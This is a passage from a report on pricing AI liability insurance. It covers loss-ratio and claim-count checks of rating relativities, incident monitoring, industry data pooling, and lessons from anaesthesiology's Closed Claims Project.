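If a plan's relativities are accurate, every class should have a similar loss ratio, which is the share of premium spent on claims. In this plan, the ratio should be about 50 percent. If it were 60 percent for lenders and 40 percent for retailers, the insurer would be undercharging lenders relative to retailers. Provided the figures were reliable, it would have to multiply the lenders' relativity by 60/40, raising it from 3.5 to 5.25.

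Claim counts are easier to trust than loss ratios, because one huge claim can't distort them. The insurer should file the number of claims it predicts for each class, then compare that with the number it gets. If claims arrive independently, the standard error of that comparison, as a share of the prediction, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of claims predicted. An excess of 25 percent is therefore twice the standard error once the insurer has predicted 64 claims. Before any discounts, each lender expects one claim every five years, so the wait depends on how many lenders the data cover:

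| Excess over predicted claims | Predicted claims needed | 20 lenders | 100 lenders | 2,000 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 4 years | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 64 | 16 years | 3 years | 2 months |
| 10% | 400 | 100 years | 20 years | 1 year |

These times are optimistic because they leave out the delay before claims arrive, and a check of this size would still miss a real excess about half the time. Checking loss ratios takes longer. If claim sizes vary as much as in the earlier credibility example, the insurer with 100 lenders would need 32 years instead of three. Adding factors also lengthens the wait. In a mathematical bound Xu and colleagues derive for their own pricing method, the data needed to show an improvement grow roughly in proportion to the number of features.

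A small insurer can still detect a large pricing error. With 20 lenders, it expects four claims a year. If that prediction is right, the chance of nine or more is about 2 percent, so nine claims should trigger a review. This check should count all claims from one fault in a shared model as a single event. Otherwise, one bad update will look like a separate pricing error for each customer it affects.

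### What regulators can watch sooner

Errors are far more common than claims. At the 0.2 percent error rate in the earlier test example, 32,000 conversations would produce about 64 errors, and the retailer's chatbot handles that many conversations in 12 days. An insurer could read samples of conversations from each class and learn within months whether agents on lower-risk models make fewer serious errors. If the classes have the same error rate, the insurer loses its main reason for charging them differently.

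Regulators can also track incidents per million requests in each class. Someone other than the insurer's pricing staff should collect the incident reports and pass on only the totals, so that no customer pays more for reporting honestly.

To judge whether a discount encourages customers to improve their controls, an insurer can track the share who do. If 30 percent of lenders add a second approval for large payments in the year after a credit begins, that figure includes some who would have done so anyway, so the insurer needs a comparison group. Charging similar lenders different prices to create one could be unfair discrimination. The insurer could instead offer a free test to half its lenders, chosen at random, and see whether they fix more faults than the rest.

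Malpractice insurers' experience shows why this comparison matters. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* describes an Alabama insurer that in 1990 began giving anaesthetists a 20 percent credit for using two monitors, one for a patient's oxygen and one for breathing, and documenting their use. A Colorado insurer published safety guidelines but offered no discount for following them, and its claims and premiums still fell. A fall in claims after the Alabama credit would therefore be weak evidence that the credit caused it.

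### Pooling claims and incidents

An insurer covering 2,000 lenders could detect a 25 percent excess from two months of claims. No AI insurer is likely to have that many soon, though several together might. Insurers hold back from pooling their claims data mainly because they see it as an advantage over competitors. US law is a smaller obstacle, according to Trout and colleagues, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool this data despite antitrust rules. Major cyber insurers formed a data pool only in 2021. The pool, CyberAcuView, analyses its members' combined data and reports back to them.

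Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose by sharing data, because the data go out of date in months and figures such as how often an agent makes things up don't help attackers the way details of a security breach might. This is plausible, but a new insurer's few claims may be the only information it has that its competitors lack. Regulators could make sharing data a condition of approving any factor that rests on judgement.

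Everyone would need to use the same form. Trout and colleagues suggest recording what happened, the type of system and model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any logs. They want industry bodies such as ACORD, which writes standard insurance forms, to produce the template. Testing a rating plan also requires the form to include the customer's class for each factor and the number of requests the customer made. Insurers must also report the number of requests made by customers with no claims, or nobody can calculate a claim rate.

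Regulators can collect some of this themselves. Trout and colleagues propose an AI supplement to insurers' annual reports, like the one the NAIC already uses for cyber, covering the number of policies, premiums and loss ratios. Regulators could use it to see whether the market as a whole charges enough, but they would need a data call for individual claims to check whether 3.5 is the right relativity for lenders.

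A national incident database would cover harm that never reaches an insurer. Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS wants one modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because pricing needs data on how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would help most with rare failures that no single insurer sees twice, but less with prices unless reports included dollar losses.

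### What the Closed Claims Project achieved

The anaesthetists' joint study of malpractice claims is close to what AI insurers need. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 percent of insured US doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for patient injuries. Their professional society began the Closed Claims Project in 1984 to find out why. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how it worked. Volunteer anaesthetists visited insurers, read the files of finished claims and filled in a standard form. Project staff checked each form, and the database left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

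The project could find patterns too rare for any one hospital to notice. In 14 of the first 900 claims, a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, although staff had handled the emergency properly by the standards of the time. The researchers suggested giving adrenaline earlier, and later reports from other doctors supported this.

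Breathing problems were the largest group of severe cases. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989) reported that reviewers thought two monitors used together could have prevented 93 percent of the preventable mishaps. The reviewers were judging in hindsight, but the society considered the project's findings when it wrote standards requiring such monitors.

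Posner (2001), in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*, compared claims by the decade of the injury:

| Share of claims | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Death or brain damage | 56% | 32% |
| Caused by breathing problems | 36% | 14% |
| Ended in a payment | 64% | 45% |

These shares would also fall if patients filed more claims for minor injuries. The project had no data on how many anaesthetics the insured doctors gave, so it couldn't calculate the risk per patient. Cheney acknowledges that it can't prove cause and effect. But the types of claim suggest that the monitors helped. Claims for inadequate ventilation, which monitors can detect, became less common, while the share involving difficulty inserting a breathing tube, which monitors wouldn't prevent, stayed about the same. Premiums also fell, which suggests that severe injuries did decline.

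An AI version should copy the standard form, the expert reviewers and the anonymity, and add the count of requests. It also has to be faster, because a claim took about five years from the injury to reach the anaesthetists' database, and an AI agent may have gone through seven generations by then. Reviewers should therefore read AI claims while they are still open, and a law should stop the other side from using the reviewers' notes in court.

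### Signs that a plan is failing

Some problems will show up in an insurer's records long before the claims can settle anything. Any of these signs should prompt a review before the plan's expiry date:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Customers with good test results leave, and those with poor results stay | The discounts are too small |
| Nearly everyone earns the test credit, but live error rates don't fall | Deployers have learned to pass the test |
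| Many customers report usage just below a threshold | The exposure base is easy to game |
| Underwriters often depart from the filed relativities | The plan leaves out something they think matters |
| Loss ratios improve while the insurer denies more claims or adds exclusions | Customers have less cover, not less risk |
| New firms can get quotes only from surplus lines insurers | The plan's caps are too tight, or the insurer is avoiding firms with no record |
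| The insurer files again with the same judgements and no new data | Nobody is testing the plan |
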